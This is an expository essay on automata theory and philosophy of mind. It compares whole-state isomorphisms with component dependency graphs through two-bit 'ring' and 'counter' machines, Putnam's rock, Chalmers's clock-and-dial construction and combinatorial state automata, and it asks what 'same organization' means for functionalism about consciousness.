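# Whole-state transitions and component dependencies: when two automata share the same causal organization

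## Two descriptions of one machine: whole-state transitions and component dependencies

An automaton is an abstract machine that moves from one state to another in discrete steps, following a fixed rule. Computer scientists use automata to model programs and circuits, biologists use them to model networks of genes and neurons, and philosophers of mind use them to state what it would take for two physically different systems, such as a brain and a computer, to have the same organization. There are two common ways to describe an automaton. One treats the condition of the whole machine at a given moment as a single state and lists which state follows which. The other divides the machine into parts and lists which parts affect which. Two machines can match completely under the first description and still differ in how their parts affect one another. Philosophers disagree about which kind of match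 two systems would need to have the same conscious experience.

Mathematicians who study networks of simple automata use both descriptions. *On the Dynamics of Bounded-Degree Automata Networks* (Aracena, Bridoux and colleagues, 2025) first treats a network only as a function from total states to total states. It then takes a "dual point of view" and describes the network as a set of automata connected by arcs, where each automaton updates its value from the values of its neighbors. The paper notes that the function alone leaves out the computational side of the model.

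### Total states and transitions

The total state of a machine is its complete condition at one moment. A finite-state automaton (FSA) consists of a finite list of total states and a rule that gives the next one. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1996) distinguishes two versions. In an FSA without inputs, the rule assigns exactly one successor to each state. In an FSA with inputs and outputs, the rule assigns a next state and an output to each combination of state and input. Chalmers calls the states in both versions "monadic" because they have no internal structure, and their names serve only to tell them apart.

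The transition graph of a machine without inputs has one point for each total state and an arrow from each state to its successor. Exactly one arrow leaves each point, although several may arrive at the same point. Because there are finitely many states, every path eventually returns to a state it has already passed through and repeats from there. The graph therefore consists of one or more cycles, sometimes with paths leading into them. A fixed point, which is a state that is its own successor, is a cycle of length one.

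Two very small machines will serve as the running example. Each has two bits, x and y, and so four total states: 00, 01, 10 and 11, with x written first. The first machine, the "ring", follows the rule

F(x, y) = (not y, x).

The new first bit is the opposite of the old second bit, and the new second bit is a copy of the old first bit. Starting from 00, the ring runs through 10, 11 and 01 and then returns to 00. The other machine, the "counter", follows the rule

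G(x, y) = (x xor y, not y),

where "x xor y" equals 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. From 00 the counter runs through 01, 10 and 11 and back to 00, which is to say that it counts 0, 1, 2, 3 in binary and starts over. Its lower bit, y, alternates at every step. Its upper bit, x, changes only when the lower bit was 1, as when one carries a digit in addition.

### Matching one transition graph to another

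To compare two machines, one needs a function h that takes each total state s of the first machine to a total state h(s) of the second. Most such functions are of no interest, since they pair up states without regard to what happens next. A whole-state mapping has to respect transitions as well:

h(F(s)) = G(h(s)) for every total state s.

If the first machine steps from state s to state s′, the second machine must step from the partner of s to the partner of s′. Pairing each ring state with the counter state of the same name fails this test, because the ring goes from 00 to 10 while the counter goes from 00 to 01. The following pairing passes it.

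| Ring state s | Ring's next state F(s) | Partner h(s) | Step, then look up: h(F(s)) | Look up, then step: G(h(s)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 10 | 11 | 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 01 | 00 | 11 | 00 | 00 |

This mapping is also one-to-one and covers every state of both machines, so it is a whole-state isomorphism. The two transition graphs are the same apart from their state names. Bridoux, Picard Marchetto and Richard (2024), in *Interaction graphs of isomorphic automata networks II*, call such machines "isomorphic" or "conjugate".

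Not every whole-state mapping is an isomorphism. Suppose we map each counter state to its lower bit, so that 00 and 10 go to 0 while 01 and 11 go to 1. The condition still holds if the second machine has two states, 0 and 1, and alternates between them. But this mapping merges states, so we cannot reconstruct the counter's four-state cycle from the two-state machine.

Isomorphic machines share every property that depends only on the shape of the transition graph. Bridoux and colleagues note that these properties include the number of fixed points, the number and length of the cycles, and the number of steps a machine can take before it enters a cycle. The ring and the counter are isomorphic, so no such property can distinguish them.

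### Components and dependencies

So far the two bits have served only as names for the states. They can also be treated as components, parts that each take their own values. A component's value at a given moment is its substate. A machine with n components, each with q possible values, has qⁿ total states, so ten bits give 1,024. The rule for the whole machine splits into n local rules, each of which gives one component's next value as a function of the current total state.

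The dependency graph, which mathematicians call the interaction graph, has one point for each component. It has an arrow from component j to component i if there is at least one total state in which changing j alone would change i's next value. For instance, if a component's rule is "x and y", changing y makes a difference only when x is 1, but the graph still includes an arrow from y to that component. A missing arrow from j to i means that changing j makes no difference to i's next value under any setting of the other components. An arrow may also run from a component to itself.

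One can draw the graph for a two-bit machine by flipping each bit in turn while holding the other fixed, and comparing the next states.

| Bit flipped | States compared | Ring: next states | Counter: next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, with y = 0 | 00 and 10 | 10 and 11: only y differs | 01 and 11: only x differs |
| x, with y = 1 | 01 and 11 | 00 and 01: only y differs | 10 and 00: only x differs |
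| y, with x = 0 | 00 and 01 | 10 and 00: only x differs | 01 and 10: both differ |
| y, with x = 1 | 10 and 11 | 11 and 01: only x differs | 11 and 00: both differ |

In the ring, flipping x changes only the next value of y, and flipping y changes only the next value of x, so the dependency graph has two arrows, one in each direction. The counter's graph has three arrows: from y to x, from x to itself and from y to itself. Because there is no arrow from x to y, resetting the upper bit, x, at any moment would leave the lower bit, y, alternating as before, whereas in the ring a change to either bit affects the other.

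Since the transition graphs are the same, this difference must come from how the pairs of bits label the states. A cycle of four points has a dependency graph only once its points are labeled 00, 01, 10 and 11. There are 24 ways to label them, but rotating the labels around the cycle leaves the machine unchanged, so there are only six distinct machines. Picard Marchetto and Richard (2021), in *Isomorphic Boolean networks and dense interaction graphs*, list all six, including the ring and the counter, and find three different dependency graphs. Two machines have the ring's pair of arrows. The other four have the counter's pattern, with y as the independent bit in two and x in the other two.

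The pairing between the ring and the counter sends the ring state (x, y) to the counter state (y, x xor y). The counter's upper bit corresponds to the ring's second bit, but the counter's lower bit corresponds to whether the ring's two bits differ, not to either bit alone. The ring changes exactly one bit at each step, so its bits alternately agree and differ, and the pairing matches this alternation to the counter's lower bit. Starting the pairing at a different point on the cycle yields three further isomorphisms, and in each the lower bit again corresponds to whether the ring's bits agree.

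The dependency graph records whether one component affects another, but not how. A machine that swaps its two bits, sending (x, y) to (y, x), has the same two arrows as the ring. But 00 and 11 are fixed points, and 01 and 10 alternate with each other, so its transition graph is not isomorphic to the ring's. The distinction matters in biology because, as Bridoux and colleagues point out, researchers often have a good approximation of which genes influence which, but not of the resulting dynamics. Philosophers who speak of a system's organization usually mean more than the arrows. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) uses the term "causal topology" for the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, apart from what the parts are made of. This pattern includes the update rules as well as the arrows.

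### From abstract machines to physical systems

The ring and the counter are mathematical objects, whereas brains and computers are physical ones. A physical system implements an automaton when the system's causal transitions mirror the automaton's rules. For an FSA without inputs, Chalmers requires a mapping f from physical states onto the states of the FSA. For every transition P → Q in the FSA's table, being in a physical state that f maps to P must cause the system to enter a physical state that f maps to Q. The mapping normally assigns many physical states to the same FSA state. In an electronic circuit, for example, any voltage within a certain range may count as a 1.

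On a causal account of implementation, a machine's earlier states must cause its later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates this with a rock that warms in the morning sun by one degree, then another, then a third. If its successive temperatures are mapped to 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock appears to implement a machine that alternates between two states. On the causal account it does not, because the sun produces each change and the rock's being at one temperature does not cause it to reach the next. In the evening, the same rock at the same temperature might well cool down.

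The definition also covers every transition in the table, including any that never occur in practice. If a system passes through the right sequence once, but the table contains other states and nothing determines what the system would do in them, it has not met the condition. This was part of Chalmers's reply to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that every ordinary physical object implements every FSA without inputs. For the ring and the counter, following the right sequence once and satisfying the whole table are equivalent, since a single run takes each machine through all four of its states.

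The definition does not mention parts. Suppose an engineer builds the ring out of two electronic switches, each of which sets the other. The device implements the ring, considered as an FSA. But the counter, considered as an FSA, has the same transition graph, so the device also implements the counter, by the mapping f followed by the pairing h. Nothing in the device has to behave like a lower bit that alternates regardless of what the other bit does. Chalmers introduced the combinatorial state automaton, whose total state is a list of component values, in order to place conditions on the parts as well.

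### Same organization, same experience

These distinctions matter for consciousness because of functionalism, the view that what makes something a pain or a belief is its role in the system it belongs to, not its internal constitution (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). Many philosophers take a similar view of conscious experience. As Mogensen (2025) describes it in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, a system's material does not matter to whether it is conscious, provided that its parts stand in suitable causal relations to one another and to the system's inputs and outputs. It would follow that two systems with the same organization have the same experience, but this claim is indefinite until its defenders say what "same organization" means.

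Functionalists have not always meant the same thing by functional organization. In the 1960s Putnam proposed that mental states are the states listed in a machine table, which gives the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. Each of these is a state of the whole system, and for that reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most functionalists today characterize mental states differently. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers argues that systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. He specifies an organization by its components, the possible states of each component, and how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all of them. Mogensen uses a similar definition but disputes one of Chalmers's main arguments.

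The ring and the counter have the same organization if organization depends only on the table, but not if it also includes dependencies among components. Machines with more than two bits can also be isomorphic while having very different dependency graphs. Anyone who ties experience to organization therefore has to decide whether a whole-state isomorphism is enough for two systems to have the same experience, or whether their parts must correspond as well.

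## How a mapping of whole states is built and what it leaves out

A whole-state mapping can pair an automaton with an object that nobody would take for a computer. Putnam describes how to build such a mapping in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), and states as a theorem that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton." Almost every ordinary object is an open system, meaning that outside influences such as light and gravity can reach it. *The Multiple-Computations Theorem* (2022) calls Putnam's theorem his strongest and most influential formulation of the idea. *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir 2022) traces similar arguments to the 1970s, when Ian Hinckfuss suggested that a bucket of water in the sun could be taken to have a person's functional organization. John Searle later claimed that the wall behind him was running the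 WordStar word processor, but he gave no proof. Putnam's argument is more useful because it supplies the mapping.

### Putnam's rock

A rock's maximal state is its complete physical condition at a given moment. Putnam argues that a rock is never in the same maximal state twice, because radiation from natural clocks in its surroundings keeps changing it. He divides the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 into one-minute intervals and groups together all the maximal states the rock passes through in each. This produces seven physical states, s₁ to s₇, which do not overlap and which the rock enters in order.

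Putnam's sample FSA has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B, so in seven steps it has to go through ABABABA. He maps the physical state "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" to A, and "s₂ or s₄ or s₆" to B. Philosophers call such an either-or state a disjunction. The rock is then in an A state for the first minute, a B state for the second, and so on until 12:07. The same method works for any FSA without inputs. We list the sequence of states it would go through, assign one interval to each, and join the intervals assigned to the same state. For the ring, the groups are "s₁ or s₅" for 00, "s₂ or s₆" for 10, "s₃ or s₇" for 11, and s₄ alone for 01.

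Many readers are suspicious of the disjunctions, since s₁ and s₅ need have nothing in common except their place in the sequence. But ordinary physical states are often disjunctive too. Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that very different arrangements of particles can give an object the same thermal energy, and that a computer may store the same value as different electrical signals in different places. Chalmers also does not base his case on the oddity of the groups. He sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out, and the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter. Other philosophers restrict which physical states may be grouped together, and for them the argument may fail at this point.

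On the "simple mapping account", implementation requires only a structure-preserving mapping, so a rock would be running every algorithm at once. Shagrir's example is the problem of placing n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The rock would be solving it by both a slow method and a fast one, and computer scientists would have no reason to look for the fast one. *Computation in Context* (2024) reports that most philosophers consider the account untenable, although Shagrir notes that Paul Schweizer defends it.

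Chalmers's own objection is that Putnam's construction does not guarantee the transitions between states. When we say that a system in state A goes to state B, we mean that it would do so however it came to be in A. But had a little more heat reached the rock at 12:03, it might have entered a condition that belongs to none of the seven groups. Putnam argues that a mathematically omniscient being could work out the rock's path from its state at one moment, but the calculation also uses the outside influences acting on the rock in the following minutes. Chalmers replies that the next state is unsurprisingly fixed once those influences are given, and that they are not part of the state that is supposed to bring it about.

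The construction also leaves out any state that the automaton does not visit. For example, the machine that swaps its two bits alternates between 01 and 10, but stays at 00 or 11 if it starts there. If it starts at 01, the mapping assigns all seven intervals to 01 or 10, and no condition of the rock corresponds to 00 or 11. We could assign to 00 some condition that the rock was never in, but we would have no reason to think that a rock in that condition would behave as the table requires. Putnam's mapping therefore matches only one run of the machine. The ring visits all its states, but its transitions in the rock are still accidents of what happened between 12:00 and 12:07.

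Putnam anticipated an appeal to what would have happened otherwise. He replied that such claims depend on how similar one possible world is to another, and that this similarity is vaguer than the notion the claims are meant to explain. He was objecting to the claim that if the rock had not been in state A, it would not have gone on to state B. Chalmers needs only the claim that a system in state A goes to state B in all, or perhaps most, circumstances. This is an ordinary lawlike claim, and it doesn't require ranking possible worlds.

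*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still uses the single-run argument. Its premise is that any physical system can, over a finite period, be interpreted as carrying out any computation. It concludes that if computational structure alone determined consciousness, then rocks, clouds, rivers and the economy could be conscious. Because the premise covers only a finite period, it supports this conclusion only if matching one run is enough for implementation. But the argument doesn't need that assumption, because Chalmers found a way to match the whole table.

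### A clock and a dial

In the same 1996 paper, Chalmers shows that a system can meet his objections if it has only a clock and a dial. A clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that can be set to any of a number of positions and stays where it is set. The result surprised people at the time. Sprevak recalls that philosophers, including Chalmers in his earlier work, had generally assumed that Putnam's argument could be defeated by requiring the right behavior in circumstances that never actually arise.

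We write [i, j] for the physical state in which the clock is in its i-th state and the dial is at position j. The clock advances while the dial stays put, so [i, j] leads to [i+1, j]. If the dial is actually at position 1, we map [1, 1] to the FSA's starting state, [2, 1] to the next state, and so on for as long as the clock runs. If this leaves out some FSA state P, we map [1, 2] to P, [2, 2] to P's successor, and so on. If any states are still left over, we map [1, 3] to one of them and continue in the same way. Each new dial position covers at least one more of the FSA's finitely many states, so the process ends. Finally, for each FSA state, we form the disjunction of all the physical states mapped to it.

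The swapping machine needs three dial positions:

| Dial position | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 2 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

To check the mapping, call it f and let F be the automaton's rule. By construction,

f([i + 1, j]) = F(f([i, j])) for every clock state i and dial position j.

This is the condition for a whole-state mapping, with the clock and dial as the first machine and the FSA as the second. It holds in every row of the table. If the dial never leaves position 1, the system is never in a state that corresponds to 00. But if someone had set the dial to 2, the clock would have run as usual and taken the system from one 00 state to another, as the table requires. The transitions are also reliable because the clock is reliable.

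The last state of the clock is a problem because it has no known successor. Chalmers solves this by assuming a clock with infinitely many states, which he thinks most continuous physical systems probably contain. A clock that returns to its starting state also works if its period fits the automaton's cycles, as it can for the ring and the swapping machine.

The theorem is slightly weaker than Putnam's, since it covers only systems with a clock and a dial. But marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and Sprevak observes that putting a wristwatch inside almost anything would give it both parts. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes results of this kind to our freedom to define physical states as we like, including as disjunctions. That freedom is necessary, but the construction also depends on how little structure an FSA without inputs has, since each starting state leads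 to just one path. The clock supplies a path, and the dial, through its different settings, supplies as many separate paths as the graph needs. Chalmers concluded that automata of this type are too simple to describe a mind, and he turned to automata with inputs.

### Adding inputs, outputs and a memory

An automaton with inputs can have a transition graph that branches. Putnam did not claim that a rock implements every automaton of this type. A system that implements one must at least accept suitable inputs and produce suitable outputs, and Putnam accepted that we cannot choose these as freely as we choose internal states. Sprevak explains that if any physical event could count as an input or output, we could treat the thin outer layer of a rock as a system and apply Putnam's method to that. We therefore have to specify the physical type of the inputs and outputs, such as keystrokes for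 inputs and written text for outputs.

Putnam claimed that, for these automata, any system with the right inputs and outputs also has the right internal states. He concluded that "functionalism", if correct, "would imply behaviorism!" Behaviorism is the view that having a mind consists in being disposed to behave in certain ways, and functionalists had meant to improve on it by taking internal organization into account. Putnam's claim also matters to cognitive scientists because, as Sprevak notes, they often agree about what people do in a task but disagree about the internal process behind it.

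Putnam's proof again covers only the inputs that the system happens to receive, and this time adding a clock and a dial does not help. Suppose an FSA has two states, On and Off, and pressing a button switches it between them. It starts in Off, so after one step it should be in On if someone pressed the button and in Off if nobody did. But the clock and dial go from [1, 1] to [2, 1] in either case, and we cannot map [2, 1] to both On and Off.

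Chalmers solves this by adding an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a device that makes a mark for each input and never erases any. We now label each physical state [j, i₁, …, iₙ], where j is the dial position and i₁, …, iₙ are the inputs so far. We map [1] to the starting state of the FSA, and [1, i₁, …, iₙ] to the state the FSA would reach from there after receiving that sequence of inputs. If some FSA states can't be reached from that starting state, we map [2] to one of them and repeat the process, using further dial positions as needed. For the push-button machine, every record with an odd number of presses maps to On, and every record with an even number maps to Off.

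This mapping cannot run into the earlier conflict, because two different histories never lead to the same physical state. Each record has exactly one predecessor, which we find by deleting the last entry. If d is the FSA's rule for the next state, then

f([j, i₁, …, iₙ, i]) = d(f([j, i₁, …, iₙ]), i)

for every record and every possible next input i, whether or not that input ever arrives. The equipment is also cheap. With two possible inputs at each step, there are about 10³⁰ possible histories after 100 steps, but the device needs only 100 marks to record the one that occurred.

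While the dial is at 1, the system produces the right outputs because we assumed that it has the right input-output behavior. It must also produce the right outputs at the other dial positions, which correspond to states that the FSA would never reach from its usual starting point. Chalmers's proof therefore works only if the assumption about input-output behavior covers every dial position that the mapping uses.

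His main example meets this condition automatically. One automaton outputs zero whatever the input. A second takes a number, tests exhaustively whether it is prime, and outputs zero at every step and at the end, whatever the result. The two have exactly the same behavior. So a device that always outputs zero implements the prime-testing automaton once we add a dial and an input memory.

Suppose that the tester divides its number by 2, 3, 4 and so on, one division per step, and that the memory adds a blank whenever a step passes without a new number. We map the record "9" to the state in which the tester has just received 9. We map "9, blank" to the state in which it has divided 9 by 2 and found a remainder of 1, and "9, blank, blank" to the state in which it has divided 9 by 3 and found no remainder. The memory has done no division and holds only a 9 and two blanks. We did the arithmetic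 ourselves when we built the mapping, by working out what the tester would do with a 9. Chalmers calls the result counterintuitive but accepts that it follows if the automaton is an FSA.

The memory may seem idle, since the device would output zero without it. Chalmers considers requiring that internal states be causally relevant to the outputs, but he doubts that this would work. If a machine really tests for primes and then outputs zero regardless, its calculation makes no difference to the output either. According to Shagrir, Chalmers later required, in a 2012 reply to critics, that the memory and the dial be causally connected to the outputs. This rules out the zero device with its idle recorder, but the same requirement applied to all internal states would also rule out the machine that really tests for primes.

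The consequence for functionalists is close to the one Putnam announced. Chalmers imagines two people who behave identically and who each carry a dial in their pocket and a video camera that records their inputs. They implement the same FSAs, so a functionalist who relies on FSAs has to count them as mentally the same, whatever happens in their heads.

Chalmers also gives an argument based on a standard theorem. Any two FSAs with the same input-output behavior implement a common, simpler FSA, which we obtain by merging states that would give the same outputs for all future inputs. For the prime tester and the zero device, the common machine has a single state and always outputs zero. Suppose a system implements two automata that both account for its behavior, and the more complex automaton implements the simpler one. Plausibly, the system owes its cognitive properties to the simpler automaton,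 and the more complex one only adds detail. But then any two systems that behave alike would have the same cognitive properties. Chalmers concludes that functionalists who want to avoid behaviorism must either give up this principle or stop using FSAs as the basis of cognition.

### The ring on a clock face

All these mappings leave out the dependencies between components, so even a clock can implement the ring. The clock needs only one hand that jumps a quarter turn at each step, from 12 to 3 to 6 to 9 and back to 12. We can map its four positions to the states of the ring, or equally well to those of the counter.

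| Position of the hand | Next position | Ring state (x, y) | Counter state (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 00 | 00 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | 01 |
| 6 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| 9 | 12 | 01 | 11 |

The clock satisfies the ring's whole table and leaves no transition unused. It does so lawfully, because wherever we put the hand, the next position is the one that the ring's rule requires.

Yet no part of the clock holds x or y. In a ring built from two switches, one switch's position is x and the other's is y. In the clock, we read both from the position of a single hand. Under the ring's labels, x is 1 when the hand is at 3 or 6, and y is 1 when it is at 6 or 9. Under the counter's labels, x is 1 when the hand is at 6 or 9, the same positions that make y equal 1 in the ring. Moving the hand from 12 to 3 changes only x if we read the clock as a ring, and only y if we read it as a counter.

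The dependency graphs showed that x affects y in the ring but not in the counter. The clock satisfies both tables, so satisfying a table cannot settle whether x affects y. We could even rename the four states P, Q, R and S without changing the FSA. Requiring more transitions, or more reliable ones, tests the order of total states more strictly but places no condition on what those states are made of.

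*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) illustrates the missing information with a two-bit machine called a right-shift automaton. The paper gives one diagram for the transitions between total states and another for the machine's "logical architecture", in which each bit is a small automaton connected to the other. Putnam's method and Chalmers's extensions of it reproduce only the first type of diagram. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise observes that the original arguments required very little of the mapping and assumed "monolithic" states, an assumption Chalmers dropped in his combinatorial state automata.

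## Combinatorial state automata: matching component by component

The total state of a combinatorial state automaton (CSA) has a separate entry for each part of a system. In his 1996 paper on Putnam's rock, Chalmers designed the CSA for systems such as the brain, in which billions of neurons interact.

### The definition

The internal state of a CSA is a list of values, or vector, written [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], where the raised numbers mark positions in the list. Each entry is a component and can take a finite number of different substates. Inputs and outputs are vectors too. For each component there is one update function, which gives its next substate from the whole current state vector and the current input vector. Each element of the output vector has a function of the same kind. A single transition then has the form

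([I¹, …, Iᵏ], [S¹, …, Sⁿ]) → ([S′¹, …, S′ⁿ], [O¹, …, Oˡ]).

The ring is a CSA with two components, no inputs or outputs, and the update functions "not y" and "x". Larger machines can also be written as CSAs. In *On Implementing a Computation* (1994), Chalmers describes how to do this for a Turing machine, in which a head moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols. One entry of the vector holds the head's internal state. Each square of the tape has its own entry, which records its symbol and whether the head is there. The vector can be infinitely long if suitable restrictions keep the rules from encoding infinite amounts of information, but Chalmers considers a tape of 10²⁰⁰ squares ample for cognitive science.

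A physical system implements a CSA if we can divide its internal state into physical substates [s¹, …, sⁿ] and map the substates of each part onto those of the corresponding component, so that the transitions agree. If the system's state and input map to [S¹, …, Sⁿ] and [I¹, …, Iᵏ], that state and input must reliably cause the system to enter a state and produce an output that map to the ones in the CSA's table. As with an FSA, this must hold for every transition in the table. Chalmers also requires the parts to be independent and each to occupy its own physical region.

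For a system without inputs, we can write the condition as an equation. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the current states of the n parts, Tᵢ the physical rule for part i, Fᵢ the update function of component i, and fᵢ the map from one to the other. Then

fᵢ(Tᵢ(p₁, …, pₙ)) = Fᵢ(f₁(p₁), …, fₙ(pₙ)) for every i and every combination of part-states.

This is the condition for a whole-state mapping, except that n separate maps replace the single map h, and each depends on the state of only one part. The pairing between the ring and the counter does not have this form, because the counter's lower bit depends on both of the ring's bits.

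Many update functions use only a few components. In such cases, Chalmers says, we can require a restricted conditional: if those few components are in the specified substates, the component being updated goes to the required next substate. For the lower bit of the counter, this means that 0 leads to 1 and 1 leads to 0, whatever the value of the upper bit.

### The same power, stricter conditions

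An FSA can simulate any finite CSA, so finite CSAs have no more computational power than FSAs. To construct the FSA, we treat each possible vector as one undivided state and copy the transitions. A CSA with n components, each with k substates, becomes an FSA with kⁿ states and the same input-output behavior. The ring, for instance, becomes a cycle of four states, P, Q, R and S.

Any system that implements the CSA also implements this FSA, since we can combine the n maps into one. The reverse does not hold, because the clock with a single hand implements the four-state cycle but does not have two parts to serve as x and y. Chalmers writes that a CSA implementation must consist in "a complex causal interaction among a number of separate parts."

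To show how strict the conditions are, Chalmers considers a CSA with 1,000 components and 10 possible substates for each. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ state vectors, and from each one the system must move to the right one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible successors. He estimates that the chance of an arbitrary set of states meeting these constraints is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But this calculation does not explain why CSAs are harder to implement than FSAs. The FSA that simulates this CSA has just as many states and transitions, and a clock with a large enough dial could in principle implement it. The chance is that low only if we fix the mapping in advance, whereas Putnam chooses the mapping to suit the system.

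CSAs are harder to implement because they allow far fewer mappings. There are (2ⁿ)! ways to pair the total states of two n-bit machines one-to-one. A component-wise pairing has to match each bit with a bit, which we can do in n! ways, and for each bit we can either keep or swap 0 and 1, which gives n! × 2ⁿ pairings in total.

| Bits in each machine | One-to-one pairings of total states | Component-wise pairings |
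|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 8 |
| 3 | 40,320 | 48 |
| 10 | a number with 2,640 digits | 3,715,891,200 |

Delaplace (2014), in *Analogous Dynamics of Boolean Network*, reaches the same formula, 2ⁿ × n!, while addressing a different question. Several networks may fit biologists' observations but lead to different predictions about unobserved behavior. Delaplace therefore asks which relabelings of the total states preserve a network's updating policy. If the network updates one component at a time, exactly these component-wise relabelings preserve it.

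The restriction also lets Chalmers describe minds without inputs, which he had found FSAs too simple to describe. Someone who is blind, deaf and paralyzed may have no working inputs or outputs and still have a mind. A CSA without inputs or outputs can describe such a person because it specifies what would happen if a particular neuron were in a different state.

### A separate record for each component

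One might try to extend the input-memory trick to CSAs by giving each component its own memory. Chalmers considers a three-component system in which input I changes the state [a, b, c] to [aI, bI, cI], where a, b and c are records and aI is record a with I added at the end. We would then map each record to a substate of its component.

This fails once we recombine the records. Suppose a machine has two bits, x and y, that swap values whenever someone presses a button. Record a stands for x = 0, record b for y = 1, record b′ for y = 0, and P for a press.

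| Records before | State (x, y) | Records after a press | Required state | What aP must stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [a, b] | 01 | [aP, bP] | 10 | x = 1 |
| [a, b′] | 00 | [aP, b′P] | 00 | x = 0 |

The record aP is the same in both rows, so it cannot stand for both values. If we were implementing only the corresponding FSA, we could map [aP, bP] and [aP, b′P] separately, since they are different total states. For the CSA, we have to determine x from the first record alone, which contains no information about y.

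We can repair the trick by having every component copy all the others. In Chalmers's version, [a, b, c] with input I becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI]. Each new record determines the whole previous state and the input, so we can work out which substate it should stand for, even after recombining the parts. But the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. With n components the factor is n, so a system modeled on a brain would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could implement a CSA this way, although it remains logically possible.

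### Why the arrows carry over

The attempt with separate records failed because the formal machine had an arrow from y to x but the physical system had no corresponding influence. The same is true in general and follows directly from the definitions. We assume that the system has no inputs, each total state determines the next, all combinations of part-states are possible, and each map fᵢ covers every substate of its component.

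Suppose the formal dependency graph has an arrow from j to i. By the definition of an arrow, there are two formal states, S and S′, that differ only in component j and for which

Fᵢ(S) ≠ Fᵢ(S′).

For every component other than j, choose one physical part-state that maps to its value in S, which is also its value in S′. For part j, choose one state that maps to its value in S and another that maps to its value in S′. Because all combinations are possible, these choices give us two physical total states, p and p′, that differ only in part j. By the implementation condition,

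fᵢ(Tᵢ(p)) = Fᵢ(S) ≠ Fᵢ(S′) = fᵢ(Tᵢ(p′)).

A function cannot give two values for the same argument, so Tᵢ(p) and Tᵢ(p′) must differ. Changing part j alone therefore changes the next state of part i, so the physical system also has an arrow from j to i. If the machine has inputs, the same reasoning works with the input held fixed.

Now suppose the physical system has an arrow from j to i, so that two states p and p′ differ only in part j and have different values of Tᵢ. If fᵢ is one-to-one, it maps those values to different substates of component i. The formal states that correspond to p and p′ must then lead to different next values of component i. Since these formal states can differ only in component j, the formal graph also has an arrow from j to i. The two dependency graphs are therefore identical when all the maps are one-to-one.

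When the maps are many-to-one, the physical system may have extra arrows. Suppose an engineer builds the counter from two switches and counts any voltage above 3 volts as a 1. When the lower switch comes on, it settles at 5 volts if the upper switch was off and at 4.8 volts if the upper switch was on. The physical graph then has an arrow from the upper switch to the lower one, but the formal graph does not, since both voltages count as 1. Extra arrows can lead only into parts whose maps merge several physical states. They never change which formal value the part takes next, so the formal description leaves them out. Implementing a CSA therefore guarantees that the physical system has all the formal arrows, but not that it has no others.

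The two-switch ring implements the counter as an FSA, but it cannot implement it as a CSA, whichever switch we assign to which bit. Each bit in the counter affects its own next value, but neither switch in the ring affects its own next position.

The system with ever-growing records is consistent with the proof, since each of its parts depends on all the others. It has every dependency that the formal machine has, and usually many more. Chalmers still thinks it should not count as an implementation. He suggests that we might require a uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, or require the component states to be causally relevant in some further way, but he leaves the details open.

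### Three grades of match

Two automata can match by having the same transition graph, the same dependency graph, or both the same dependency graph and the same update rules. In each case we ignore differences in naming. For transition graphs, we ignore the names of the total states, and for update rules, the names of the components and of each component's values.

The same arrows can go with very different rules. Compare these two machines:

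A(x, y) = (x and y, x or y)

B(x, y) = (x xor y, x xnor y)

The function "xnor" is the opposite of "xor" and equals 1 when the two bits are the same. In both machines, each bit's next value depends on both current bits, so both dependency graphs have all four possible arrows, even though the machines' transitions are quite different.

| State | Next state in A | Next state in B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 |
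| 01 | 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 |

Machine A has three fixed points and machine B has only one, so no renaming can make their transition graphs the same. The dependency graph also doesn't show a difference in how the bits affect each other. In B, flipping either bit always changes both next values. In A, flipping a bit always changes just one of them, and which one depends on the other bit. As *Non-monotony and Boolean automata networks* (2011) explains, the interaction graph specifies which influences apply to each automaton, but the set of local transition functions entirely defines the network.

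One might hope that two machines with the same transition graph and the same dependency graph would have to have the same rules, but two bits are enough for a counterexample:

C(x, y) = (x and y, x and not y)

D(x, y) = (not x and y, x xor y)

Machine C counts down from 3 in binary and stops at 0, going through 11, 10, 01 and 00. Machine D goes from 10 to 01, then to 11, and stops at 00. Their transition graphs have the same shape, a single path of four states that ends in a fixed point. Their dependency graphs also match, because in both machines each bit's next value depends on both current bits. But no component-wise renaming turns one machine into the other. Each of C's update functions gives one value in three states and the other value in one, and exchanging 0 and 1 or exchanging the two bits cannot change that split. D's second bit is updated by "x xor y", which gives each value in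 two states.

| Pair of machines | Same transition graph | Same dependency graph | Same update rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ring and the counter | yes | no | no |
| The ring and the swapping machine | no | yes | no |
| A and B | no | yes | no |
| C and D | yes | yes | no |
| The ring and (y, not x) | yes | yes | yes |

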